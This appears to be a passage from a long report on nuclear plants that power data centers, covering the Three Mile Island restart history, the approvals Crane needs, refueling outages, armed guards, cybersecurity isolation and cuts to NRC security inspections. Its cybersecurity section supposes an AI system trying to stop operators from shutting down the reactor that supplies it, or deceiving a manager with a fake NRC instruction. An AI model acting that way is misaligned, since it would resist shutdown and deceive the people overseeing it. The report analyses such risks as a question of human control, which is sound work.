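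The cheating delayed the case twice. The commissioners had announced that they wouldn't decide on a restart until the licensing board ruled on the cheating, and the board took almost ten months after reopening the hearings to do so. Then, in May 1984, an NRC appeal board found that the cheating might be a symptom of wider failures in training and called for more evidence. The licensing board took another 11 months to find the training adequate.

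This adds up to about 21 months of extra proceedings, but the reactor couldn't have run for all of that time anyway. In 1981, a corrosive chemical got into its cooling water and damaged the steam generators, and the repairs took years. Investigators were also examining leak tests falsified at unit 2 before the accident. Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to one criminal charge over those tests and no contest to six others.

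### The vote and the lawsuits

Many people living nearby opposed restarting unit 1. One group argued that the NRC should consider the psychological stress a restart would cause, and the issue reached the Supreme Court, according to *TMI-2*, a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, another opposition group. In 1983, the Court ruled unanimously that federal environmental law didn't require the NRC to weigh harm caused by fear of an accident.

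In May 1982, most voters in three nearby counties opposed the restart in a non-binding referendum. The commissioners replied that the NRC "is not a legislative body" and had to decide based on its own safety requirements.

On May 29, 1985, the commissioners voted four to one to allow the restart. They said the law gave them no choice once the company had dealt with the problems that justified the immediate order, even though one minor issue was still before the licensing board. A new company, GPU Nuclear, had taken over the plant and replaced most of the senior managers. The training staff had grown from seven to 55. The commissioners rejected an earlier staff proposal to hold the reactor to 25% power at first, with NRC inspectors present around the clock. But they required the company to raise power in stages, on a schedule the staff approved.

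Commissioner James Asselstine dissented. He thought the company had a pattern of breaking the rules, and that the other commissioners had dealt with each violation separately and settled for moving a few people to other jobs. He believed the company took serious action over the cheating only when it saw that the issue could further delay the restart. His criticism is also evidence that withholding permission works. GPU Nuclear had a strong reason to rebuild its training department while the reactor was off, and a fine might not have achieved as much.

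Within minutes of the vote, opponents asked a federal appeals court to reverse the decision, which Pennsylvania's governor and both its senators had urged the NRC to delay, The Christian Science Monitor reported. The court put the restart on hold on June 7. It heard the case later that month and decided it on August 27, according to the Third Circuit's *In re Three Mile Island Alert, Inc* (1985). The full court then voted ten to two against hearing a further appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation : Power Plant Restart OKd*. On October 2, the Supreme Court declined to extend the hold, according to its order in *Three Mile Island Alert, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1985). Operators started the reactor the next day and took another three months to return it to full service, according to the Associated Press' *Reactor Successfully Shut Down in Test to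 Restart TMI Plant* (1986).

GPU Nuclear had told the NRC that each month of delay cost its customers $6.7 million. At that rate, the lawsuits cost them about $26 million. The whole shutdown from July 1979 would have cost about $500 million, though the monthly figure must have changed with fuel prices.

### Microsoft's agreement

Unit 1 then ran until September 20, 2019, when its owner closed it for economic reasons. In its final year it had produced more than 99% of its possible output. On September 20, 2024, Constellation announced that it would restart the reactor and rename it Crane.

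Microsoft agreed to buy Crane's output for 20 years. The company wants to match its data centers' electricity use with carbon-free power, according to Nuclear News' *NRC posts hearing notice for Crane license amendments* (2026). Hall (2026) reported in *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses toward 2027* that Crane will send its 835 MW to the regional grid, which will offset what Microsoft's data centers use elsewhere.

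Those data centers draw on the grid whether or not Crane runs. If the NRC refused permission, Microsoft would lose a source of carbon-free power it had planned on, and the region would have 835 MW less to meet growing demand. That could make it harder to connect new data centers.

### Why the license doesn't allow fuel in the reactor

A closed nuclear plant keeps its license because someone still has to look after its used fuel. Crane's license runs until April 19, 2034. When a plant closes, its owner certifies to the NRC that it has permanently stopped operating the plant and permanently removed the fuel from the reactor. Once the NRC has put both certifications on file, the license no longer allows the owner to run the reactor or put fuel in it.

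The NRC's rules don't specify how to authorize a restart after the two certifications, but the agency noted in 2021 that no law or regulation prohibits one. Constellation has therefore asked for an exemption that would let it withdraw both certifications. Moore, who leads Constellation's licensing work on the restart, explains this approach in *Returning the Crane Clean Energy Center to an Operating License Basis*.

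The exemption isn't enough by itself, because the rest of the license also changed after the closure. Constellation moved the used fuel into dry casks and drained the storage pool and most of the plant's major systems. It reduced its emergency and security plans to cover only the casks, cut back operator training, and no longer had to keep a simulator. It removed no major components, which makes a restart much easier, though the plant needs new main transformers.

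### The approvals Crane still needs

Constellation asked for the exemption in November 2024. It applied in July 2025 to amend the operating license and technical specifications, and in October 2025 to restore the emergency and security plans. The NRC is reviewing all four requests together. Final approval comes near the end of the process, after the steps that test whether the plant and its staff are ready.

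| Step, in order | Who does it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the control room simulator | NRC | Finished in December 2025 |
| Train and license operators | Constellation trains them; the NRC examines them | About 90 in training in July 2026 |
| Inspect restored equipment and safety programs | NRC | Under way |
| Practice the response to an accident | Constellation, the state and five counties, with FEMA and the NRC as evaluators | Planned for February 2027 |
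| Restore site security to the standard for a working reactor | Constellation, with NRC inspections | Amendment under review |
| Send a readiness letter listing the remaining work | Constellation | Due after the exercise |
| Approve the exemption and three amendments | NRC | Under review |
| Withdraw the two certifications | Constellation | Not yet allowed |

Constellation can load fuel only after the last of these steps. It must then test the reactor and raise its power before Microsoft gets the electricity it agreed to buy.

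Crane needed its simulator early because operators train and take exams on it. The NRC's *Christopher M. Crane Clean Energy Center* (2026) gives December 16, 2025 as the date the agency finished inspecting it. It is unclear how many of the roughly 90 trainees have licenses yet. If they all passed, Crane would have more than four times the 20 license holders it would need for five shift rotations. Some will probably drop out or fail, and the company may want extra trainees because it can't borrow licensed operators from its other plants. A shortage of licensed operators would delay the restart even if the NRC gave permission.

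FEMA, the federal disaster agency, is reviewing the evacuation and response plans for the area within ten miles of the plant. NRC officials and local responders have experience with these plans because the plant closed only seven years ago. The February exercise could still expose a problem that takes time to fix.

In September 2026, the NRC found that the restart would have no significant environmental impact. Constellation told World Nuclear News that the project was ahead of schedule. Nuclear News' *RIC session addresses reactor restarts* (2026) reports that speakers at an NRC conference in March expected the agency's review to be ready by March 2027. Since the emergency exercise has to come first, Crane is unlikely to get permission to load fuel before late February.

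New fuel may reach the site sooner. In June 2025, Constellation asked for a separate amendment to receive and store it, according to the NRC's project page, *Christopher M. Crane Clean Energy Center*. A company spokesman said in July 2026 that the fuel should arrive by the end of the year. Permission to store the fuel doesn't include permission to load it into the reactor.

### Why a hearing may not delay the restart

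Opponents had until April 27, 2026, to request a hearing on the license changes. A hearing would be less likely to keep the reactor off today than in the 1980s. The NRC has determined that the amendments involve "no significant hazards consideration", a legal category for changes that don't significantly increase the risk of an accident, create a new kind of accident, or reduce safety margins. The agency can approve such amendments while a hearing is still pending.

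Congress gave the NRC this power in 1983, partly because of Three Mile Island. A court had ruled that people living nearby had a right to a hearing before the NRC let the company vent radioactive gas from unit 2. Under the 1983 change, opponents could win a hearing and Crane could still start before the hearing ended. They would then have to persuade the NRC or a court to stop a reactor that was already running.

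### Getting Crane's power onto the grid

Crane also needs enough transmission capacity, which the NRC doesn't control. PJM approved a connection from 2027, but found that the upgrades needed to deliver all of the plant's output safely might not be finished until after 2030. News reports of this analysis said Crane might not connect until 2031. Constellation's chief executive, Joseph Dominguez, said there would be no delay of several years, according to Nuclear News' *Constellation seeks FERC help with Crane restart* (2026).

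Constellation also owns Eddystone, a plant near Philadelphia with two 380 MW units that burn gas or oil. The units have capacity interconnection rights, which allow a generator to sell capacity to PJM. On June 1, 2026, FERC waived PJM's usual rules so that Constellation could transfer 760 MW of these rights from Eddystone to Crane, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026).

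The transfer covers about 91% of Crane's planned output. FERC found that the transfer could "potentially" let Crane operate fully before the end of 2030. Eddystone's units can keep generating electricity but can no longer sell capacity. If FERC had refused the transfer, Crane might have run below full power for years even with every NRC approval.

### What happened at Palisades

Palisades in Michigan went through this process first. Its previous owner closed it in 2022 and sold it to Holtec, which began dismantling it but did nothing irreversible. The NRC approved a return to operating status just over two years after its first discussions with the company. In August 2025, the plant moved back into the inspection program for working reactors. By March 2026, inspectors had spent more than 5,400 hours there.

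Holtec didn't begin loading fuel until August 2026, a year after the change in status, and then had to pause because of the tilted fuel assembly. The gap at Crane might be shorter, but NRC approval doesn't mean that power will follow within weeks. Old equipment and mistakes during the work can also delay a restart.

The NRC wrote its restart inspection manual while preparing for Palisades, and deliberately made it general enough to use at other plants. That gives Constellation a clearer idea of what inspectors will look for. Moore still told the March conference that "there's no script here", unlike in the ordinary plant operations he was used to. Another lesson was to hold public meetings close to the plant, because people are less likely to attend one an hour away.

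### Public objections in 2026

*Nuclear Regulatory Commission panel hears worries, but mostly support* (Hall, 2026) reports that most speakers at a February 2026 meeting supported the restart, though some had concerns. About 50 people came to another meeting in July. One asked whether plans to evacuate schools and nursing homes would work if the people responsible fled. Ray McKinley, a regional safety director at the NRC, said he would stay and respond. Brett Klukan, an NRC lawyer, conceded that the plans depend on responders being selfless.

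Scott Burnell, an NRC spokesman, added that an accident would probably develop over hours or days, leaving time to decide what to do. Many accidents do, including the one in 1979, but a few hours is not much time to evacuate a nursing home. The February exercise should give better evidence than the officials' assurances, although people in an exercise know they aren't in danger.

Patricia Longenecker, who lives in a neighboring county, objected that there was no plan to remove the radioactive waste left by the 1979 accident. An NRC inspector replied that 99% of unit 2's fuel had already gone to Idaho. That reply only partly answered her, because workers will take the remaining fuel and contaminated concrete out of the reactor building, but some of it may stay in storage on the island.

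Dave Allard, who used to run Pennsylvania's radiation protection bureau, had no concerns about the emergency plans but worried about staff cuts at the NRC and FEMA. McKinley acknowledged that the cuts had created challenges but said the NRC still had enough skilled people for a thorough review. Allard also criticized a proposal to drop the principle that companies should keep radiation exposure as low as they reasonably can. Burnell answered that the existing standards would apply to Crane's restart.

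Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objects more broadly to all three restarts. He told the Associated Press that the plants were designed for the natural disasters of their era, while climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and severe. He thinks the owners could make the plants safe enough if they spent enough, but that they aren't doing so. His concern is relevant to Crane, which stands on an island in a river that floods.

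### Refusing permission compared with ordering a shutdown

| | Ordering a running reactor to shut down | Refusing to let Crane start |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to make the case | The NRC, which must give reasons and support them with evidence if the company objects | Constellation, which must show that the plant meets the rules |
| What happens if nobody acts | The reactor keeps running | The reactor stays off |
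| How fast it works | Within 36 or 48 hours in the 1987 and 1979 orders | At once, because the reactor is already off |
| Electricity the grid loses | The plant's full output | None, though an expected new supply doesn't arrive |

The NRC can keep Crane shut down without proving that it is dangerous, by asking another question, scheduling another inspection or waiting for a missing document. The 1979 order came to work in much the same way. The NRC had to justify it at first, but unit 1 then stayed shut down for years while the company tried to satisfy the agency.

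The law limits the NRC's power to withhold permission. If the NRC refused the application, Constellation could demand a hearing and then go to court. If the NRC never decided, a court could order it to, though judges usually give agencies a lot of time for technical reviews. The NRC's reasons for refusing or delaying would also have to fall within its legal authority, which probably doesn't cover harm from a customer's AI systems.

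Delay is expensive for Constellation. It is spending $1.6 billion on the restart, partly financed by a $1 billion federal loan, and plans to employ 600 people at the plant. It will have spent much of the $1.6 billion before the NRC makes its final decision. If Microsoft pays about $83 per megawatt-hour, the rate estimated earlier for Amazon's contract, Crane would earn about $1.7 million a day at full output. A year's delay would then postpone roughly $600 million in revenue.

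Refusing a restart disrupts the grid less than shutting down a working plant, because PJM doesn't have to replace 835 MW at short notice. This probably makes it easier for the NRC to insist on repairs or better training.

Once Crane is running, the NRC would have to issue an order to stop it, as with any other plant. Microsoft's agreement would last until about 2047 if deliveries began in 2027, but Crane's license expires in 2034. Constellation plans to apply in early 2029 for an extension to 2054. If it applies at least five years before the license expires, NRC rules allow Crane to keep running until the agency decides, even if that is after 2034.

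## Refueling outages

Once Crane is running, it will have to stop about every two years to refuel, as it did before 2019. Susquehanna shuts down one of its two reactors each spring, alternating between them. These shutdowns happen without an order because the fuel runs down, which neither the owner nor the customer can prevent.

### Why a reactor has to stop

All the large US power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel. The fuel sits in a thick steel vessel with a bolted lid, and the water is at about 70 times atmospheric pressure in a boiling water reactor and about 150 times in a pressurized water reactor. Opening the lid on a running reactor would make the water flash into steam, and the fuel would lose its cooling. The crew therefore has to stop the reactor, cool it and release the pressure before opening the lid to refuel. Some other reactor designs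 can be refueled while running.

A fresh core contains more uranium-235, the isotope that splits most easily, than the chain reaction needs. Control rods and other neutron absorbers hold the reaction back. As the uranium-235 runs down and fission products build up, operators gradually withdraw the rods and the other absorbers lose their effect. After 18 or 24 months, the rods are fully withdrawn and the reactor can no longer hold full power.

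During each refueling outage, workers replace about a third of the fuel and rearrange the rest, according to *Why Refuel a Nuclear Reactor Now?*, an article by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group. Each fuel assembly, a bundle of fuel rods, therefore spends roughly three cycles in the reactor, or four and a half to six years.

### Coasting past the end of the fuel

A reactor that can't hold full power can still run at lower power. The fuel is then cooler and less xenon builds up, so fewer neutrons are absorbed without causing fission and the chain reaction can continue. Operators call this coasting down, because the power keeps falling as the fuel is used up.

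The NRC publishes every reactor's power level each morning. Its *Power Reactor Status Report for February 11, 2026* (2026) shows Susquehanna 1 already coasting at 95% power. The *Power Reactor Status Report for March 22, 2026* (2026) shows the reactor at 79% the day before its refueling outage.

| Date in 2026 | Susquehanna 1's power |
|---|---|
| February 11 | 95% |
| February 17 | 92% |
| February 26 | 88% |
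| March 14 | 82% |
| March 22 | 79% |
| March 23 to May 4 | Off for refueling |
| May 5 | 47%, rising |
| May 7 | 69%, while operators adjusted the control rods |

The reactor's power fell by about 0.4 percentage points a day. Over those 39 days, it produced as much energy as in about 34 days at full power, so a few weeks of coasting reduced total output only slightly. Another three months at the same rate would have reduced power to about 42%.

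A reactor can also keep running through a short refueling delay by coasting. Limerick 1, another Pennsylvania reactor, started refueling on April 27, a week later than scheduled, according to NukeWorker (2026), a trade site. It was coasting at 88% power on April 16, so it probably generated about six days' worth of full output in the extra week.

The owner can't delay the outage this way for long. The plant's safety analysis covers only a limited amount of coasting, and the technical specifications require some tests that staff can do only with the reactor off. A test due every 24 months can usually wait no more than 30 months. A long delay would also push the outage into summer, when electricity is more valuable.

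A company can move an outage by weeks but can't skip it, which explains why sources seem to disagree about whether outages can wait. The NRC's glossary entry *Outage (scheduled)* says a company could defer one for a strong commercial reason, while NEI argued during the pandemic that refueling couldn't be delayed.

### What happens during an outage

Operators shut the reactor down and cool it, and pumps keep removing decay heat throughout the outage. The crew unbolts the reactor vessel's lid, lifts it off with a crane and floods the space above the vessel. More than 20 feet of water shields the workers from the fuel's radiation while a machine on a bridge above lifts the fuel assemblies out one at a time.

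Fuel can't be moved unless a senior operator is directing the work, and that operator can't have other duties at the same time. The NRC also issues a narrower senior license that covers only fuel handling, so the supervisor doesn't have to come from the control room crew. A licensed operator in the control room watches the neutron monitors and stays in contact with the people moving the fuel.

Crews at pressurized water reactors often move all the fuel into the storage pool and then load the new core. At boiling water reactors such as Susquehanna's, they usually remove only the used fuel and rearrange the rest inside the vessel, which saves time, according to NEI's *What Happens During Refueling Outage* (2012). Each Susquehanna reactor holds 764 fuel assemblies, so replacing a third of them requires about 255 new ones.

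Most of the work in a refueling outage is maintenance and inspection unrelated to fuel. The plan for one outage at Susquehanna 2 included about 10,000 maintenance activities, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Unit 2 reactor at Susquehanna Steam Electric Station disconnected for routine maintenance*. While a reactor is running, radiation and heat keep people away from much of the equipment near it, and other equipment has to stay in service for safety. Workers therefore use outages to inspect the inside of the vessel, check welds and overhaul large valves. At pressurized water reactors, specialists also run probes through the thin steam generator tubes to look for cracks.

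The NRC sends specialists to join its resident inspectors for some of this work, according to an agency blog post that Kearney (2014) republished. If the NRC or the company finds a serious defect, the reactor stays off until the company repairs the defect or shows that the reactor can run safely.

Before restarting, the crew checks with cameras that every fuel assembly is in the right place, bolts the lid back on and tests the systems it has worked on. Returning to full power can take longer after a refueling outage than after a trip. Susquehanna 1 was still well below full power three days after returning to the grid.

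### How long it takes and who does the work

US refueling outages averaged 38 days in 2023 and 34 days in the first seven months of 2024, according to *U.S. summer nuclear outages declined in 2024, returning to 2022 levels* (2024), a report by the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA). In 1997, the average was more than 80 days, according to POWER's *Planning Is Key to Successful Nuclear Refueling Outages*. Refueling itself can take as few as ten days, the EIA notes elsewhere, and other maintenance accounts for most of the remaining time.

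Outages often run late. The 22 outages in fall 2025 averaged 36.4 days against a planned 29.4, according to Core Content's *Fall 2025 recap* (2026), a post on NukeWorker. Arkansas Nuclear 2 took 48 days in spring 2026 instead of the planned 30. Susquehanna 1 finished in 43 days against a schedule of 46, according to Core Content's *Susquehanna 1 completes Spring refueling outage in 43 days* (2026).

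Refueling outages at the reactors of Constellation, Crane's owner, averaged 21.5 days in 2025, about 16 days less than the industry average, according to the company's *Nuclear Reliability*.

Such short outages need many workers. Before Crane closed in 2019, more than 1,000 craft workers, most of them union members, came for each outage, according to Moore. The plant had just over 600 permanent employees. Calvert Cliffs brought in more than 1,500 electricians, pipefitters, welders and other workers for a 27-day outage on one of its two reactors, according to Constellation's *Calvert Cliffs Refueling Outage Delivers Close to $90 Million in Upgrades* (2026).

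Many of these workers travel from plant to plant. Companies schedule most outages for spring and fall, when demand for electricity is lower, so they compete for the same specialists. The NRC's report for March 22 listed 14 reactors shut down for refueling. If each needed 1,000 visiting workers, they would need 14,000 at once. A late finish at one plant could leave the next one short of workers.

### How much power Susquehanna loses

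With one reactor off, Susquehanna produces about 1,238 MW, which is 682 MW less than Amazon's full contract of 1,920 MW.

Talen's own shortfall is larger because, according to its annual report for 2025, it owns only 90% of the plant. Allegheny Electric Cooperative owns the rest. Talen's share is about 2,228 MW with both reactors running, 308 MW more than the full contract. With one reactor off, its share falls to 1,114 MW, 806 MW less than the contract.

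| Amazon's supply | Shortfall using one reactor's whole output | Shortfall using Talen's share |
|---|---|---|
| 300 MW, the original direct supply | None | None |
| 840–1,200 MW, in 2029 | None | Up to 86 MW |
| 1,680–1,920 MW, in 2032 | 442–682 MW | 566–806 MW |

One reactor could produce four times the original 300 MW. But the 2023 connection agreement limited the campus to 150 MW from each reactor, so it could have needed permission to take all 300 MW from one. Some of the campus may still use the direct supply during the next outage. Talen's annual report says the move to the grid would begin after transmission work in spring 2026 and finish in spring 2027.

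The shortfall can be larger if the other reactor isn't at full power. The NRC's *Power Reactor Status Report for April 30, 2026* (2026) lists Susquehanna 1 as off and Susquehanna 2 at 90% power for maintenance. Talen's share was about 1,003 MW, which would have left the full contract 917 MW short.

A 43-day outage at the full contract volume would leave Talen about 830,000 megawatt-hours short. At the spring 2026 prices used earlier, replacement electricity would cost $0.7 million to $1.3 million a day, less than the $1.6 million a day Amazon would pay for it.

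The carbon-free part of the contract is harder to replace, and how much an outage matters depends on how the contract counts carbon-free power. If it counts annual totals, Talen could make up the shortfall with the 308 MW it has to spare when both reactors are running, which would total about 2.4 million megawatt-hours over the year if neither reactor had any other problems. In 2025, when a refueling outage ran long, Talen's share of the plant produced about 17 million megawatt-hours, barely more than the 16.8 million the full contract would require. If the contract requires carbon-free power every hour, Talen would need another carbon-free source during each outage.

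Crane has only one reactor, so its output falls from 835 MW to zero during a refueling outage. If its outages lasted 21.5 days, Constellation's average, the plant would be offline for refueling about 3% of the time and lose around $36 million in sales per outage, using the price estimated earlier.

### How much control an outage gives people

The workforce usually has difficulty keeping a working reactor shut down. During a refueling outage, the reactor is already shut down and partly disassembled, and it stays off until enough people finish the work. This opportunity recurs every two years at each reactor.

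The advance notice weakens it. Companies set outage dates years ahead, according to Duke Energy's *See how a nuclear power plant refuels*, and PJM has to approve them. Talen can schedule its gas plants or buy power in advance, and PJM plans for many reactors to be off at once. POWER found that US nuclear capacity out of service typically peaked at 15,000 to 23,000 MW in mid-April. Amazon's 806 MW would be a small part of that.

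If workers at Susquehanna refused to finish one reactor's outage, the other reactor would keep running, normally until the following spring. To shut down the whole plant this way, they would have to keep the first reactor off for most of a year and then stop work on the second. Each day of delay would cost Talen money, which gives workers some bargaining power over pay or safety but very little over how Amazon uses its computers.

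### If workers or approvals don't arrive

A company that knows in advance it will be short of workers can postpone the outage for a few weeks and let the reactor coast down. It can also cut the list of jobs. Installing a new transformer can often wait until the next outage, but the crew can't skip fuel handling, required tests or repairs to safety equipment. During the pandemic, the NRC allowed several plants to postpone inspections. Restarting a reactor therefore takes far fewer people than the 1,000 or more who normally come for an outage.

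If the shortage appears after the vessel is open, the outage lasts longer. A shortage of people with rare skills, such as steam generator inspectors or fuel-handling supervisors, could delay everyone else's work. Talen lists the unavailability of short-term contractors among its business risks, along with strikes and other labor disputes.

A company doesn't need the NRC's permission to restart a reactor after an ordinary refueling outage. It calculates the limits for the new core using methods the agency has already approved, and sends the agency the results. The company does need permission for anything outside its license, such as a new type of fuel or more time to complete a required test. If the NRC refuses, the company could have to keep the reactor shut down, use its old fuel design, or do the test on schedule.

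### Fuel as a second dependence

The new fuel has to be at the plant before the outage starts. Mines produce the uranium, one factory converts it into a gas, another enriches it by raising the share of uranium-235, and a third turns it into pellets and builds the fuel assemblies. Only a few companies do each step. Framatome, Global Nuclear Fuel and Westinghouse make nearly all the assemblies for large US reactors.

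Changing fuel suppliers is slow because each assembly has to fit the reactor and its safety analysis. Talen warns in its annual report that a supply disruption could cause unplanned outages, but it has contracts for all the fuel Susquehanna needs through the 2028 load, more than half for 2029 and over 20% for 2030. None of its current suppliers is affiliated with Russia.

A reactor also carries up to two years of fuel, whereas most gas plants depend on a continuous supply by pipeline. If fuel deliveries to Susquehanna stopped just after the spring 2027 outage and the plant had no spare fuel, the reactor due to refuel in 2028 would start coasting down early that year, and the other would follow in early 2029. Talen would have almost a year to find more fuel before losing any output, and Amazon would have the same time to find more electricity.

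Governments have more influence over the fuel supply than the workers at any one plant do. In 2024, Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium, which had supplied roughly a quarter of what US reactors used, but it allowed waivers through 2027 so that companies could find replacements. A government that cut off new fuel to stop a reactor would still have to wait for the fuel already inside it to run down.

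## Armed guards and control of the site

Operators must pass the plant's armed guards at the start of every shift, as must visiting workers during a refueling outage. The guards work for the licensee, which employs them directly or through a security contractor. The NRC regulates and inspects a plant's security but doesn't command the guards. The closest it comes is telling a plant to move to a higher threat level, and the licensee must then take the measures it has planned for that level.

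### How many guards a plant needs

The main security rule is section 73.55 of the NRC's regulations. The current version dates from 2009 and builds on security orders issued after the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to the NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009).

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* sets a minimum of ten armed responders inside a plant's main fence at all times. Their job is to stop an attack, and they can't have other duties that might interfere with it. The company works out whether its plant needs more than ten and records the number in a confidential security plan.

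Filling ten positions around the clock takes 1,680 hours of work a week. Guards, like operators, are limited to an average of 54 hours a week, so a plant needs at least 32 people to fill those positions. Guard forces typically number well over 100 because they also staff the gates, patrols and alarm stations.

A walkout by the guards wouldn't automatically stop the reactor. The rule requires the company to have procedures for restoring the planned number of responders. The NRC doesn't license guards individually, so a company with several plants could move them between sites more easily than it could move operators, though they would still need to learn the new site. If the company couldn't find enough guards, the NRC could order a shutdown, but the plant would still need protection because the fuel would remain there.

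Guards and operators also usually belong to different unions, because federal labor law discourages unions that mix guards with other workers. That makes a joint walkout harder to organize.

### The fences and the background checks

A plant has three zones. The owner-controlled area is the land around the plant that the company controls. The protected area is inside it, behind a guarded fence, and only people with work to do there may enter. Vital areas, such as the control room and the used-fuel pool, are inside the protected area, so anyone going to one has to pass at least two barriers. The control room must also be bullet-resisting.

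People who want to enter without an escort have to pass a background check. The company looks at their criminal record, past employers and credit history, and arranges a psychological assessment. They also take drug and alcohol tests, and supervisors watch for worrying changes in behavior. To enter a vital area, they must be on a separate list, which managers must review at least every 31 days, according to the NRC's (2026) proposal to change these rules.

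Companies share a database of people denied access at other plants, so an operator whose access Talen canceled at Susquehanna could have trouble finding work elsewhere in the industry.

The company must give NRC inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees, once they have shown identification and gone through the normal security and radiation checks, according to FindLaw's *Inspections*. Staff may not warn others that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. If the company defied a shutdown order, inspectors could still go in and see that the reactor was running.

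### Whom the guards protect, and whom they keep out

Armed guards protect the operators' ability to shut down the reactor. Without them, someone who wanted the plant to keep running could walk into the control room and threaten the crew. But the guards also keep out anyone without authority who wants to shut the plant down, whatever the reason.

| Person at the gate | What the guards do | Could this person stop the reactor? |
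|---|---|---|
| Licensed operator starting a shift | Let the operator in after the usual checks | Yes, from the control room |
| Operator whose access the company has canceled | Keep the operator out | No |
| NRC inspector | Let the inspector in without announcing it | No, though the NRC can order the company to shut it down |
| Federal marshal with a court order | Let the marshal in | Only by getting the operators to do it |
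| Amazon employee | Turn the employee away, unless the company has agreed to an escorted visit | No |
| Protester who wants the reactor off | Keep the protester out and call the police | No |

The rule requires guards to prevent serious damage to the reactor core and sabotage of used fuel. A scram causes neither, so a guard would have no reason to stop a licensed operator from shutting the reactor down. Guards may use deadly force if they reasonably believe it is necessary to defend themselves or others, or where state or federal law otherwise allows it, but the rule doesn't list protecting Amazon's power supply as a reason.

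Managers could have guards remove an operator they no longer trusted, but they couldn't clear the whole control room and keep the reactor running without enough other licensed people to take over. The emergency power to depart from license conditions also covers security measures, so a senior operator could approve suspending one if, for example, a locked door was delaying people who needed to reach a pump.

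### The data center next door

The plant's guards aren't responsible for a neighboring data center. Section 73.55 covers the plant and the land its owner controls. Talen sold the campus beside Susquehanna to Amazon, so Amazon has to arrange security for its own buildings. Talen's guards have no special authority there and no duty to keep the servers running.

Talen must consider the campus when it plans the plant's security, because the rule requires it to account for local conditions. A large construction site next door, with its traffic and temporary workers, would probably count. But if both reactors shut down safely and the campus lost power, the guards would still have done everything the rule requires of them.

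### If the intruder is software

Section 73.54 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, requires each plant to have a cybersecurity plan that the NRC has reviewed and approved. Plants isolate digital equipment critical for safety and security from outside networks, including the internet, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Cyber Security*. This equipment includes computers that monitor and control safety systems and "help the reactor operate", according to another NRC page.

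In 2014, the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to limit the rule to equipment that could directly cause core damage or sabotage of used fuel. The agency refused, according to its *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks*. Under the narrower version, companies might not have had to protect some equipment that can't damage the fuel but affects the plant's output, which its customers depend on.

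Because of this isolation, an AI system in a data center can't just send a command over the internet to stop operators from shutting down the reactor that supplies it. An official who wants to shut down the reactor because the AI system is dangerous can't do that over the internet either.

Isolating a plant's computers has limits as a defense. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *6 Things to Know about the 2020 Cyberattack and Nuclear Power Plants* points out that even isolated computers need software updates, and that a plant's internet-connected business systems hold personal information that someone could use to blackmail staff. An AI system with no connection to the controls could also try to deceive people, for instance by sending a manager a fake NRC instruction. Operators would defend against this mainly by checking the plant's own instruments and phoning the NRC.

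### Fewer hours of security inspection

The commissioners approved a large cut in security inspections in early April 2026, about a week after the cuts to safety inspections. They replaced eight of the 11 inspection procedures with two new ones, according to their decision memo. The table uses figures from the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) to compare inspection time for a typical plant before the change and under the staff's plan.

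| Inspection | Hours a year before | Hours a year in the staff's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Mock attacks | 131 | 48 to 69 |
| Cybersecurity | 35 | 21 |
| Everything else | 121 | 80 |
| Total | 287 | 149 to 170 |

The final total may differ because the commissioners changed the staff's plan for mock attacks. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says the agency still expects to use "about half the resources previously needed". It says the new program concentrates on how well a plant's security works as a whole, whereas the old one checked a list of separate requirements. Resident inspectors will take over some of the routine checks.

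The cut to cybersecurity inspections is the hardest to justify. They will take place every three years instead of every two, and software threats can change a great deal in that time. NRC staff said earlier inspections had produced many findings, which they expected with a fairly new requirement, and that companies now comply better. But they also acknowledged that the change could delay the discovery of problems companies don't find themselves, just as plants are installing more digital equipment.

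### The end of NRC-led mock attacks

In a force-on-force exercise, a team of mock attackers tries to reach equipment whose loss could damage the fuel. The attackers and the plant's guards carry weapons fitted with laser gear instead of live ammunition, and controllers judge what would have happened. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the NRC has run these exercises since 1991, at first every eight years at each plant and every three years after 2001.

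In 2004, the nuclear industry hired Wackenhut, a security company that guarded about half of US plants, to supply the mock attackers for force-on-force exercises, which raised concerns about conflicts of interest. The following year, Congress required the NRC to conduct security evaluations, including these exercises, at least every three years and to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results.

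In the current three-year cycle, which began on January 1, 2026, the NRC will still lead one exercise at each plant and inspect another run by the company. Companies can take a larger part in writing the scenario for the NRC's exercise. After the cycle ends in 2028, the company will run a single exercise and the NRC will only observe it. NRC staff must send the commissioners a plan for this change by June 2028.

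The NRC will also stop labeling exercises "effective" or "ineffective." Until now, a plant whose guards failed received a green finding, the lowest level. The staff argued that pauses and simulated explosions can distort the result, and that the labels encouraged companies to dispute scenarios instead of learning from mistakes. Companies must still correct the weaknesses they find, and inspectors can still write findings about other problems an exercise reveals.

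Edwin Lyman argued in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) that having plant managers run the future exercises creates conflicts of interest and violates the law. He compared the exercises to professional wrestling. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, told Nuclear News that the agency would still choose the target and that companies would make the scenarios more realistic because they know their plants better.

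Lyman's legal argument is uncertain. The law requires the NRC to conduct the evaluation but doesn't explicitly require it to run the exercise. It also lets the NRC decide what steps against conflicts of interest are "necessary and appropriate". His practical objection is stronger. A company knows where its defenses are weak and has a reason to avoid a scenario that would expose an expensive problem. NRC approval of the scenario helps only if the reviewers can recognize what is missing.

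The NRC's staff had asked for more testing than they got. They wanted the agency to lead two exercises during each inspection, because a single exercise can end quickly or involve only part of the guard force. They also warned in their paper that scenarios written by companies could vary in quality.

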